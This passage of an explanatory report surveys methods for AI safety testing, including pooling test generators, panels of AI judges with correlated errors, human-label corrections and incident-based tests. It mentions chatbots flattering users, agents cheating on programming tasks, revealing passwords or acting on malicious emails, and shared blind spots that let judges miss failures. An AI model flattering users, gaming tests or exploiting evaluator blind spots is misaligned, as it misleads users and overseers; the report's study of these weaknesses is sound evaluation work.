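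| First three steps, tests mixed by weight | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from mixing the tests in equal amounts. Much of that improvement is dilution, because a model that wrote a third of the questions has an advantage on only that third. With three generators, dilution alone would reduce a self-bias of 0.100 to about 0.033, and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031. Weighting added little. It needs many generators to work well, as the correlation between the weights and real self-bias was 0.453 with three generators and 0.948 with seven.

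Correcting the answer key raised the share of labels that o3-mini judged correct only from 87.7% to 89.2%. By that measure, about one label in nine was still wrong after several models had compared their answers.

### Choosing varied texts and rewording them

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce self-bias in their translation tests without adding a generator. Each model had written 200 texts per language. For each text, they counted the short sequences of letters it shared with the five most similar texts by the same model, and they kept the 50 texts with the least overlap. The table compares these with 50 texts picked at random, averaged over Bemba and Aymara. Negative numbers mean that a model favours itself.

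| Self-bias | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, random texts | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writing only, most varied texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writing and grading, random texts | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writing and grading, most varied texts | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The filter helped less when the models also graded the translations. In that case, only Gemini's self-bias fell substantially, so varied texts cannot make up for bias in the grading.

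A text can also differ from the others because it is nonsense. Of the 253 pairs of models that Davey and colleagues compared, only eight gave less similar answers than pairs of people did. All eight included a very small model whose text in languages other than English had become incoherent. A filter that selects for variety therefore needs a separate check that the texts make sense.

A second model can also reword the texts to hide the first model's habits. Xu and colleagues warn that the rewriter may add biases of its own. Silencer limits this by choosing a rewriter at random for each question, so no single model's style dominates. On its own, this step lowered self-bias from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics but made no real difference in commonsense reasoning. Rewording could also damage a safety test, because a safety-trained rewriter might soften a stalker's request or turn a question in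 Nigerian Pidgin into standard English.

### When the outlier is right

In the worked example, test C lost its weight because its results differed from those of the other tests. Model C may have written a biased test, or the only test that exposed a real weakness in model B. The scores would be the same in both cases, so the loop would discard the test.

Suppose generators A and B write scenarios that test whether a chatbot flatters novelists, while generator C writes similar scenarios about business plans. A chatbot that is honest with novelists but flatters company founders would do poorly only on C's test. Weighting each test by its agreement with the others would then give the least weight to the only scenarios that triggered the failure.

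Yuan and colleagues have good evidence that their rule works for tests of ability. The tests it weighted most heavily also agreed best with human-written benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.965. All the questions in a mathematics test measure roughly the same skill, so a test with unusual results is probably flawed. But safety tests are meant to find failures that may appear in only a few situations, so an unusual result may be the most important one. Leaving out the weighting would also make little difference to self-bias, since equal mixing had already removed most of it.

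For safety tests, it makes more sense to keep every failure that any generator finds and then confirm each one, because averaging can hide a failure that only one generator finds. Petri 2.0, for example, averages scores over two auditors, which halves the effect of a failure that only one of them triggers. But the combined list of failures is not a failure rate. Adding generators can only make the list longer, so a developer that used five generators should not look worse than one that used two just because its list is longer.

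Keeping everything also creates more work. In the vulnerability study, each model reported an average of three to four distinct findings for every known vulnerability it found. Some of the extra findings may have been real flaws that weren't already known, but someone would have to check them.

Asking another model to confirm each finding is unreliable. *Taxi* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that check reported security flaws, describes a case in which Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order but disagreed about whether the flaw was real. In general, pairs of models that disagreed had investigated in almost the same way as pairs that agreed. The models also shared errors, so even a unanimous verdict could be wrong. Keeping only the findings that most models confirm again favours the majority over the one model that noticed something.

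### Counting what each generator adds

A developer deciding whether another generator is worth adding needs to know how many new failures it finds. Counting them requires a definition of "new", because two scenarios can look different and expose the same flaw. For agents that use tools such as email, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Tests the Testers?* counting a failure as new if the rules that would fix the known failures do not prevent it.

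For each case in an existing safety benchmark, a model writes a rule that would have stopped the unsafe action. The researchers reduce these rules to a short list and add them one at a time to the target's system prompt. They count how many newly generated tests still lead to unsafe actions. In one of these tests, the agent replied to the right invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email.

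With GPT-4o-mini as the target in an email setting, 56.4% of the new tests still caused unsafe actions when the generator first listed possible sequences of tool calls and how each could go wrong. The share was 31.8% when a model wrote unsafe scenarios directly, so a better procedure can add a lot even without another generator. With GPT-5 as the target, the share was between 6.6% and 13.4% across five settings. Chen and colleagues think GPT-5's share was low partly because it applies the rules to cases the rules don't mention, so whether a failure counts as new depends on the target as well as the test.

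These figures count tests rather than distinct failures, so twenty tests that expose the same flaw count twenty times. The share rose and then levelled off as the researchers used more tests from one generator, which they interpret as diminishing returns. But a percentage also tends to settle as the sample grows, so the levelling off is weak evidence about how many failures remain.

Chen and colleagues did not compare generators. The vulnerability study did, but it was not about safety tests. Researchers could use Chen and colleagues' rules to compare generators directly. They would write rules that fix every failure the first generator found, add them to the target's instructions, and run the second generator's tests. They would then group the remaining failures by the rule needed to fix each one, and count the groups. The first generator should get the same number of extra tests, because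 repetition alone finds more failures.

Developers also have to decide when to stop. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. Their method builds on the Good–Turing estimate from 1953:

chance of a new kind of failure ≈ kinds of failure seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

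If 200 tests reveal 12 kinds of failure and six of these appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. If a developer checks this estimate after every test and stops at the first low value, the result would be misleading, because some low values occur by luck. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop once the limit falls below a chosen level, such as 1%.

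The guarantee holds if the tests represent real use, or if the developer can reweight them so that they do. Reweighting cannot account for a situation that never appears in the tests. If no generator writes about business plans, the limit could fall below 1% while the chatbot still flatters every founder who uses it. Sampling from real conversations would reduce this risk, and Li and colleagues tried their method on records of people working with coding agents.

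## Panels of judges from different families

A single judge scoring a pooled set of tests would bring the same favouritism and mistakes to every transcript. Many developers therefore use a *panel* of several judges, whose scores a program combines by voting or averaging.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical argument for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, if each judge classifies 80% of transcripts correctly, a majority of three independent judges is right 90% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 98% of the time.

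When each judge is right less than half the time, adding more judges makes the majority vote less accurate. Suppose a chatbot's flattery is so subtle that each judge recognises it in only 40% of cases. A majority of three independent judges would catch it in 35% of cases, and a majority of nine in only 27%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two assumptions, competence and independence, are fundamentally in tension. A misleading case causes many voters to err at once, so their errors can be independent only among cases of similar difficulty. But on misleading cases, each voter may be right less than half the time. Judges with an average accuracy of 80% might recognise nearly all blatant flattery but only 40% of subtle flattery. A larger panel would then do better on the blatant kind and worse on the subtle kind.

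### Three small judges against one large one

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of smaller judges from different families instead of one large judge. The researchers, from the AI company Cohere, combined Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and compared this panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The table shows how well each agreed with people about whether answers to factual questions were correct. The measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

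| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost about an eighth to a seventh as much. It also beat each of its members on two of the datasets, but Haiku alone did best on the third.

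The panel also judged the tested models more evenly. On harder questions, the difference between the judge's scores and people's scores had a standard deviation across the tested models of 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel. In a separate ranking of chatbots, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although people had ranked that version fourth.

GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its instructions. The judges only needed to check whether the reply contained the reference answer they were given, but GPT-4 seemed to rely on its own knowledge as well. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725, still below the panel's. A judge scoring replies for flattery has no reference answer to check against, so these results may not carry over to safety tests.

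### Nine judges that count as two

The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a given panel:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation over all pairs. The formula comes from survey statistics. If each judge's error has variance s², the average of k judges has variance s² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k, while the average of n independent judges has variance s² ÷ n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. A panel of nine counts as nine independent judges if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1.

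Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven families, which gives an effective number of 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, later found that 32 judges counted as 2.0 to 2.2 on the same kinds of question, and that a different set of 32 counted as 1.7 when judging whether online comments were toxic.

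Kohli's judges classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as the right answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B.

Kohli then simulated nine judges that had the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard questions but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel's majority. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the real judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

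Choosing only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. The three pairs with the most similar errors all combined judges from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the earlier evidence that mixing families does little to reduce false agreement.

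Ambiguous questions cannot explain most of the result. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, but on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent judges.

### Better ways of combining votes

If some judges are more reliable than others, a weighted vote might do better than a simple majority. Kohli tried three methods:

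- *Dawid–Skene* estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without using the right answers. It scored 70.7% on the main test, below the simple majority, probably because judges that share mistakes appear to confirm one another.
- *Accuracy weighting* gives more weight to judges that did well on other questions with known answers. It scored 72.2%.
- *Markowitz weighting*, named after a method for choosing investments, gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It closed 21% of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

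The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap on any of four datasets. At least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 questions in the main test, so the difficulty was knowing which judge to believe.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also tried rules that discount agreement between judges with similar errors. None reliably beat a simple majority. When their program used a small set of trusted examples to choose a rule for each of eight factual datasets, it picked the simple majority every time.

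Changing the members of a panel may help more than changing the weights. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five or seven drawn from their 32 judges. A panel of the most accurate individual judges was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members, typically with judges ranked 15th or lower, raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. However, the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same questions, and some of the thousands of panels they compared will look better by luck.

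### A panel that beat every member

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had more success with a panel at Amazon. Their judges read product descriptions and decided whether the text supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or did neither. Seven models from different families each used three prompts, making 21 judge configurations.

The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations counted as about 2.6 independent judges, only slightly more than Kohli's nine did. Yet the majority vote was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration and 76.3% for the worst. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, a larger difference than in Kohli's study. Panels of three judges from different families averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

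The panel's score is somewhat too high. The researchers accepted the labels for 89% of the products without review because the panel agreed with the label intended when the example was generated. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 3%. Allowing for such errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single judge's accuracy would then be between 90%, if it made all the same mistakes, and 94%, if it made none of them. A second expert overturned only 1.2% of the labels, and at that rate the panel would stay ahead even if the best judge made none of its mistakes. So the panel probably did beat every member, but by an uncertain margin.

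This result is compatible with Kohli's because the effective number does not determine how often a majority is right. In an invented example, three judges each make 20 errors on 100 transcripts, and each pair of judges has 8 errors in common. The error correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is 2, but the number of transcripts the majority gets wrong still depends on how often all three judges err together.

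| | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Only one wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 8 | 0 | 36 | 92% |
| Panel B | 0 | 24 | 12 | 76% |

Each judge alone is right 80% of the time, so panel A is 12 points more accurate than its members and panel B is 4 points less accurate than its own. Hossain and colleagues produced a similar mismatch with real votes by altering an answer key to concentrate errors in one group of judges. The majority became less reliable, but the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

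Accuracy can also improve while the effective number barely changes. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges decide whether programs were correct, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running some of each program's tests. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the effective number stayed almost the same. All of the improvement came from the 16% of programs where the judges had split four to three, since changing one vote cannot overturn a larger majority.

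Kohli's comparison with the best judge also assumes that a developer knows which judge is best. Qwen3-32B was best on the main test, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on a similar dataset, where it scored 84.2% to the panel's 77.7%. Identifying the best judge takes labelled examples, which a developer testing for a new kind of harm may not have. A panel protects that developer from picking a poor judge, even when it can't match its best member. Picking one of Kohli's nine judges at random would give an average score of 67.5% on the main test, 4.5 points below the panel. In the Amazon study, a developer who picked one judge could have picked the one that scored 76.3%.

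### One model reviewing another's verdict

Judges on a panel usually vote separately. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a second model instead reads the first model's reasoning and answer before giving the final verdict. The first model was always Qwen2.5-72B, which answered exam questions that contained a misleading hint. The hint was a claim that most people chose a particular option (bandwagon), a claim that experts recommended it (authority), an irrelevant remark about it (distraction), or a statement that the user preferred it (sycophancy). The second model received no warning about bias. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

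| | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o alone | 81.0 | 78.0 | 93.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen, reviewed by GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 alone | 72.5 | 59.0 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen, reviewed by GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 87.5 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen, reviewed by Kimi K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

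When GPT-4o reviewed Qwen's answers, the pair did better on bandwagon and authority hints than either model alone. The review did not help with sycophancy, to which GPT-4o was more prone than Qwen. GLM-5 resisted sycophancy well and corrected most of Qwen's sycophantic answers, but it did almost as well alone as the pair did, so a developer could have addressed that bias by replacing Qwen with GLM-5.

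On its own, Kimi K2.5 did best of the three models on every bias except sycophancy, where it nearly matched GLM-5. As a reviewer of Qwen's answers, it cut accuracy on bandwagon questions from 83% to 40%. Accepting every answer would have kept accuracy at 83%, so Kimi must have overturned many correct ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that resisting a bias and correcting it in another model's reasoning are separate abilities, which describes the result without explaining why Kimi did so badly as a reviewer.

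The best reviewer therefore depends on which bias affected the first judge and on whether the reviewer can correct it without changing right answers to wrong ones. Wang and colleagues used half of their questions to choose a reviewer for each bias and the other half to test the choices. GPT-4o reviewed the first three kinds of question and GLM-5 reviewed the fourth. The average was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o reviewed all four kinds and 80.5% without review. This method requires knowing which bias is present, and a developer looking for unknown failures would not know that.

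The study does not show that a reviewer should come from a different family. In its only same-family pair, Qwen2.5-72B reviewed a much smaller Qwen model instead of another copy of itself. That pair still scored 72.5% on sycophancy, better than the pair in which GPT-4o reviewed Qwen2.5-72B. Each figure comes from only 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

### Panels in safety audits

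Some safety researchers now choose judges from model families they are not testing, as Slater and colleagues did with GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. This removes the most direct form of self-preference, although a target trained on a judge's outputs could still benefit.

Keeping the tested models off the panel is a weaker safeguard, because a judge can still come from the same family as a tested model. Shu used different models to write and judge the programs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 judged programs by Claude Opus 4.7. A majority vote limits the effect of such a relationship, because one lenient judge on a three-judge panel can change the verdict only when the other two disagree. If the panel averages scores instead, that judge's leniency still raises the result, though by less than if it judged alone.

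A panel does much less to correct errors that its members share. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the answer that people had preferred in each of 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training. The judges' error correlation was 0.60, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their individual accuracy averaged 71%, but their majority verdict was right only 68% of the time, whereas three independent judges with that accuracy would have reached about 80%. The drop may be chance on so few pairs, but there is no sign of the improvement that the jury theorem predicts for independent judges.

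Adding weaker judges can help if they make different mistakes. When the researchers combined six leading models with five small open ones, the accuracy of the majority vote on the same pairs rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. On RewardBench, a more general set of paired answers, the combined panel scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% scored by a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. A developer would need some trusted labels to tell which panel is better for a particular test.

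The voting rule also matters. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept computer code only if every judge approves it. The equivalent rule in a safety test flags a transcript if any judge objects. If the errors in the invented example were all missed failures, this rule would reduce panel B's misses from 24 to zero, but it would also cause more false alarms. Panel A would still miss the same 8, because none of its judges noticed them.

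Large panels can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each vote on 100 transcripts produce 1,000 votes, but those votes still cover only 100 transcripts. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench. In 28% of the samples, the result was statistically significant when every vote counted as separate evidence but not when each pair counted once.

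Agreement among judges is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The judges in Slater and colleagues' study agreed moderately well, with an alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, but no people scored the transcripts, so the study cannot show whether the judges were right. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time in Kohli's main test, while the first expert who checked 100 unanimous verdicts in the Amazon study overturned none. It is fairly clear whether a product description mentions a colour, but whether a reply to a novelist is kind or dishonest is a matter of judgement, so a panel that unanimously approves the reply may share a low standard of honesty. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this problem for factual claims. It estimates when judges are likely to miss the same falsehoods, then has the claims they accepted in those cases checked against outside evidence.

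## Checks that do not rely on a second model being right

If every judge on a panel has the same low standard of honesty, their scores will not show it. Finding the error takes information from outside the scores, which can come from logic, people, recorded events, harm that has already happened, known faults planted in a model, or tests exchanged between companies.

### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

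Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone cannot identify an error that all the judges share. The proof treats each score as a sum:

judge's score = true score + judge's error

Suppose three judges rate a chatbot's reply to the retired teacher for flattery, from 1 (honest) to 10. Adding any amount to the true score and subtracting it from every judge's error would leave all three ratings unchanged.

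| | True score | Errors of the three judges | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges are roughly right | 3 | −1, 0, +1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| The judges share a blind spot | 7 | −5, −4, −3 | 2, 3, 4 |

The developer sees scores of 2, 3 and 4 in both cases, so low disagreement among the judges is no evidence that they are right. More judges with the same blind spot would add more scores around 3.

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between judges. Li and colleagues compared their panel of 32 judges with people's labels and found that between 34% and 44% of the variation in the judges' errors remained after averaging. If the errors had been unrelated, about 3% would have remained.

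Using a stronger model as the standard still relies on that model being right. If it scores the reply 5 when the correct score is 3, the panel appears to be two points too lenient. If it makes the same error as the panel, the comparison does not reveal it. Afrin and Shihab compared two such standards from different model families. The correlation between their rankings of answers was 0.42 in mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of standard could change the conclusion.

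A developer can instead make an assumption about how the judges err, but the assumption may be false. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for judges that prefer long answers. The correction helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality, but made results slightly worse on two where longer answers tended to be better. On one of those two, the share of the two best answers that the method identified fell from 58% to 52%.

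### Asking about a claim and its opposite

A tester can sometimes use logic to prove that two models share an error, without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite. For example, they paired the claim that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two with the claim that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

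In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, a false-agreement rate of 10%. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. These 6 contradictions prove that the rate is at least 6%.

The other 4 errors cannot be proved this way. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they give the same answers they would if sixty-one were larger. Only someone who knows which number is larger can see the mistake. The check therefore misses errors that models make consistently, and a model trained to avoid contradictions could pass it while making just as many errors.

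In the real data, contradictions proved the existence of 71% to 98% of the false agreements between models' yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. The range was 5% to 77% for linear probes, which were more consistent because they were trained on both claims in each pair.

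A safety test could ask two judges whether a reply is an honest assessment and, separately, whether it is not. This would catch judges that say yes too readily. But judges that treat gushing praise as ordinary courtesy will consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the check would miss their error. A model that generates the opposites could also easily produce a pair of claims that can both be true, such as "the reply is kind" and "the reply is dishonest". Accepting both would then not show that a judge is unreliable.

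Gorbett and colleagues also used the probes' confidence to look for errors that don't show up as contradictions. Of the claims both probes accepted, they picked out the 10% where either probe was closest to changing its verdict. About 23% of these were false agreements, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. Human reviewers can use this to decide which claims to check first, but the method requires access to the models' internal activity, which outside testers rarely have for closed models.

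### Correcting a judge with human labels

People can label a random sample of transcripts, and the developer can use the difference between their verdicts and the judge's to correct the judge's overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all transcripts + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose an AI judge marks 22% of 2,000 conversations as flattery. People read 100 of the 2,000 and find flattery in 31, while the judge marked only 23 of those 100. Adding the 8-point difference to the judge's 22% gives a corrected rate of 30%. This works even if every available AI judge makes the same mistake, because the correction comes from people. The sample has to include conversations that the judge passed, since those contain the flattery it missed.

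Human labels can also show what kind of mistake models share. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong about a pair of sentences, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although people had chosen that label for only 16.5% of all pairs. The judges evidently chose it too often, and a developer could rewrite their instructions to address that.

The difficulty is the number of labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more capable than the target, no unbiased correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. This holds however many verdicts the judge supplies. The saving depends on r, the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true ones:

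labels needed without the judge ÷ labels needed with it ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

The theorem shows that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the target passes, then r² is at most 0.5. The ratio is then at most 2.

This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures to find. Suppose a target fails 10% of its tests and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of them. A judge that passed every reply without reading it would also be wrong on 10%. With 400 human labels and no judge, the developer could estimate the failure rate to within about 3 percentage points. The table shows how many human labels the developer would need for the same precision with unlimited verdicts from the judge as well.

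| The judge's mistakes per 100 tests | r² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 0.44 | 223 |
| 5 false alarms and 5 missed failures | 0.20 | 321 |
| 10 missed failures | 0 | 400 |

If a person needs ten minutes per transcript, 400 labels take about 67 hours. The judge saves at most 30 of those hours, and it saves none if all its mistakes are missed failures, which are the most serious errors in a safety test.

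"Capable" here refers to the judge's accuracy compared with the target's pass rate, so a judge can be the stronger model and still fall under the theorem if failures are rare. If the target fails one test in 100, the judge's verdicts must be more than 99% accurate for the limit not to apply. According to a more general version of the theorem, a judge whose error rate is a quarter of the target's failure rate could reduce the number of labels by a factor of up to eight.

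In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with pass-or-fail verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. These experiments covered exam questions and general chat, not safety. Some safety tests may allow larger savings, because it is much easier to recognise that a chatbot has given away a password than to resist every attempt to extract it.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels a study needs at a given r². If r² is 0.7, a developer with 2,000 AI verdicts needs 65 human labels to match the precision of 200 human labels alone. If r² is 0.5, the most the theorem allows, the same formula gives about 105. The developer has to estimate r² from a pilot study, and r² can vary a lot within one test. Kim cites research in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to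 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. In Kim's examples, assigning more human readers to the aspects that the judge predicts badly reduced the number of labels needed by up to 13%.

Developers have to pay for new human labels with every release, even if the judge agreed closely with people on an earlier model. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Labels also correct only the errors that the labellers notice. People who share the judge's standards, or who cannot read the language being tested, such as Yoruba, will repeat its mistakes.

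### Outcomes that a program can check

A program can check for a safety failure without relying on anyone's opinion if the failure is an event that leaves a record of whether it happened, but not if it is a quality of the answer.

| Question | What a program can check |
|---|---|
| Did the agent send a confidential file to an outsider? | The mail server's log |
| Did it cheat on a programming task? | Hidden tests that it cannot edit |
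| Did it reveal a password? | Whether the password appears in the reply |
| Did its answer change to match the user's opinion? | Its answers to users with opposite opinions |
| Would its instructions for a weapon work? | Nothing, short of a dangerous experiment |
| Did it flatter the novelist? | Nothing that settles the question |
| Did it respond well to a suicidal user? | Nothing that settles the question |

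Simple checks on wording are a poor substitute for judgement. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tried a program that searched answers for set phrases. The program labelled fewer than 1% of the answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The study's AI judge agreed closely with a person who labelled 185 of the answers (kappa of 0.86).

Even when a check uses logs or text searches instead of a second model, somebody has to decide what to record and what to search for. A search for a password will miss one that the target model spells backwards, and a mail log will miss a file sent through a chat program. A log also cannot show whether the user had authorised the action. In an audit where a model invents the tool results, the target may really ask to delete a file, but no file is deleted. A sandbox with real files makes both the request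 and the deletion checkable, but somebody has to build and maintain it.

The checking software can fail too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found errors in two public rankings of AI agents, including a grader that never ran and an action that the agent never took, and all of them looked like ordinary results. The paper proposes publishing every score with the checks that would expose such errors, which takes little effort.

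A sound check may still reveal little about a particular target. Afrin and Shihab wanted to use a set of programming problems as an exact standard, but their small model solved none of them, so the results could not distinguish better answers from worse ones. A safety test has the same problem if the target never manages to use the test's tools.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for such fixed checks in self-improving systems, but its own evidence relies partly on a model's judgment. Human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality examples, and a model calibrated against their scores rated the other 39.

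### Tests based on real incidents

Real incidents can supply a scenario that every generator left out, which none of these checks does. If a newspaper reports that a founder lost her savings after a chatbot praised her business plan, a developer can turn the report into a seed instruction and run it on the current model. Varying the business and the founder's country would show how far the failure extends. Cuevas and colleagues did something similar with fact-checks of disinformation.

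Three public collections hold most of the known cases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) gathered 9,705 news articles from them. The AI Incident Database also labels some events as variants, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as events whose causes, harms and systems are similar to those of an earlier incident. Variants could help a developer check whether a fix works beyond the original case.

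Public incident records usually lack the detail needed to reconstruct a conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level facts, while developers can collect much fuller data on their own systems. Developers can therefore write tests that match real failures more closely than outsiders can. The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which may give regulators some of that detail.

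The records also leave out many people. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studied 1,901 incidents, warns that databases miss whatever the media do not cover and contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking AI companies. An incident must pass several filters to be recorded, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the biases at each filter multiply. For example, if a harm has a 50% chance of passing each of three filters in English and a 20% chance in Yoruba, the database will hold 12.5% of the English cases and 0.8% of the Yoruba ones.

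The framework describes a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the company replaces the system before anyone identifies the problem. Poor and remote communities and people harmed in unregulated industries are especially likely to be missing.

Incident reports also miss harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from English-language sources, and warns that dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single reportable event. Every account came from an adult or an institution, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child. Reports sent directly to a developer could fill some of these gaps, but users who enjoy being flattered have no reason to report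 it.

### Cost and coverage compared

| Check | Main cost | Shared errors it can expose | Shared errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and opposite | Twice as many questions for the judges | Contradictory verdicts | Consistent mistakes |
| Human labels | Often hundreds of labels for each new target | Scoring mistakes that the readers recognise | Scenarios that nobody wrote |
| Verifiable outcomes | Building and maintaining a realistic environment | Misjudged actions | Harm that lies in the wording |
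| Incident records | Staff time to turn reports into tests | Scenarios that every generator omits | Harms that nobody reported |

Checking a judge for consistency is the cheapest way to test how it rates flattery, but also the weakest, because a judge with low standards can be perfectly consistent. A program cannot replace the judge either, because no program can settle whether praise is excessive. A developer would do better to spend most of the budget on human labels and some on incident reports. People would also need to read a sample of the transcripts from scenarios based on those reports, because the judge might mistake flattery for kindness.
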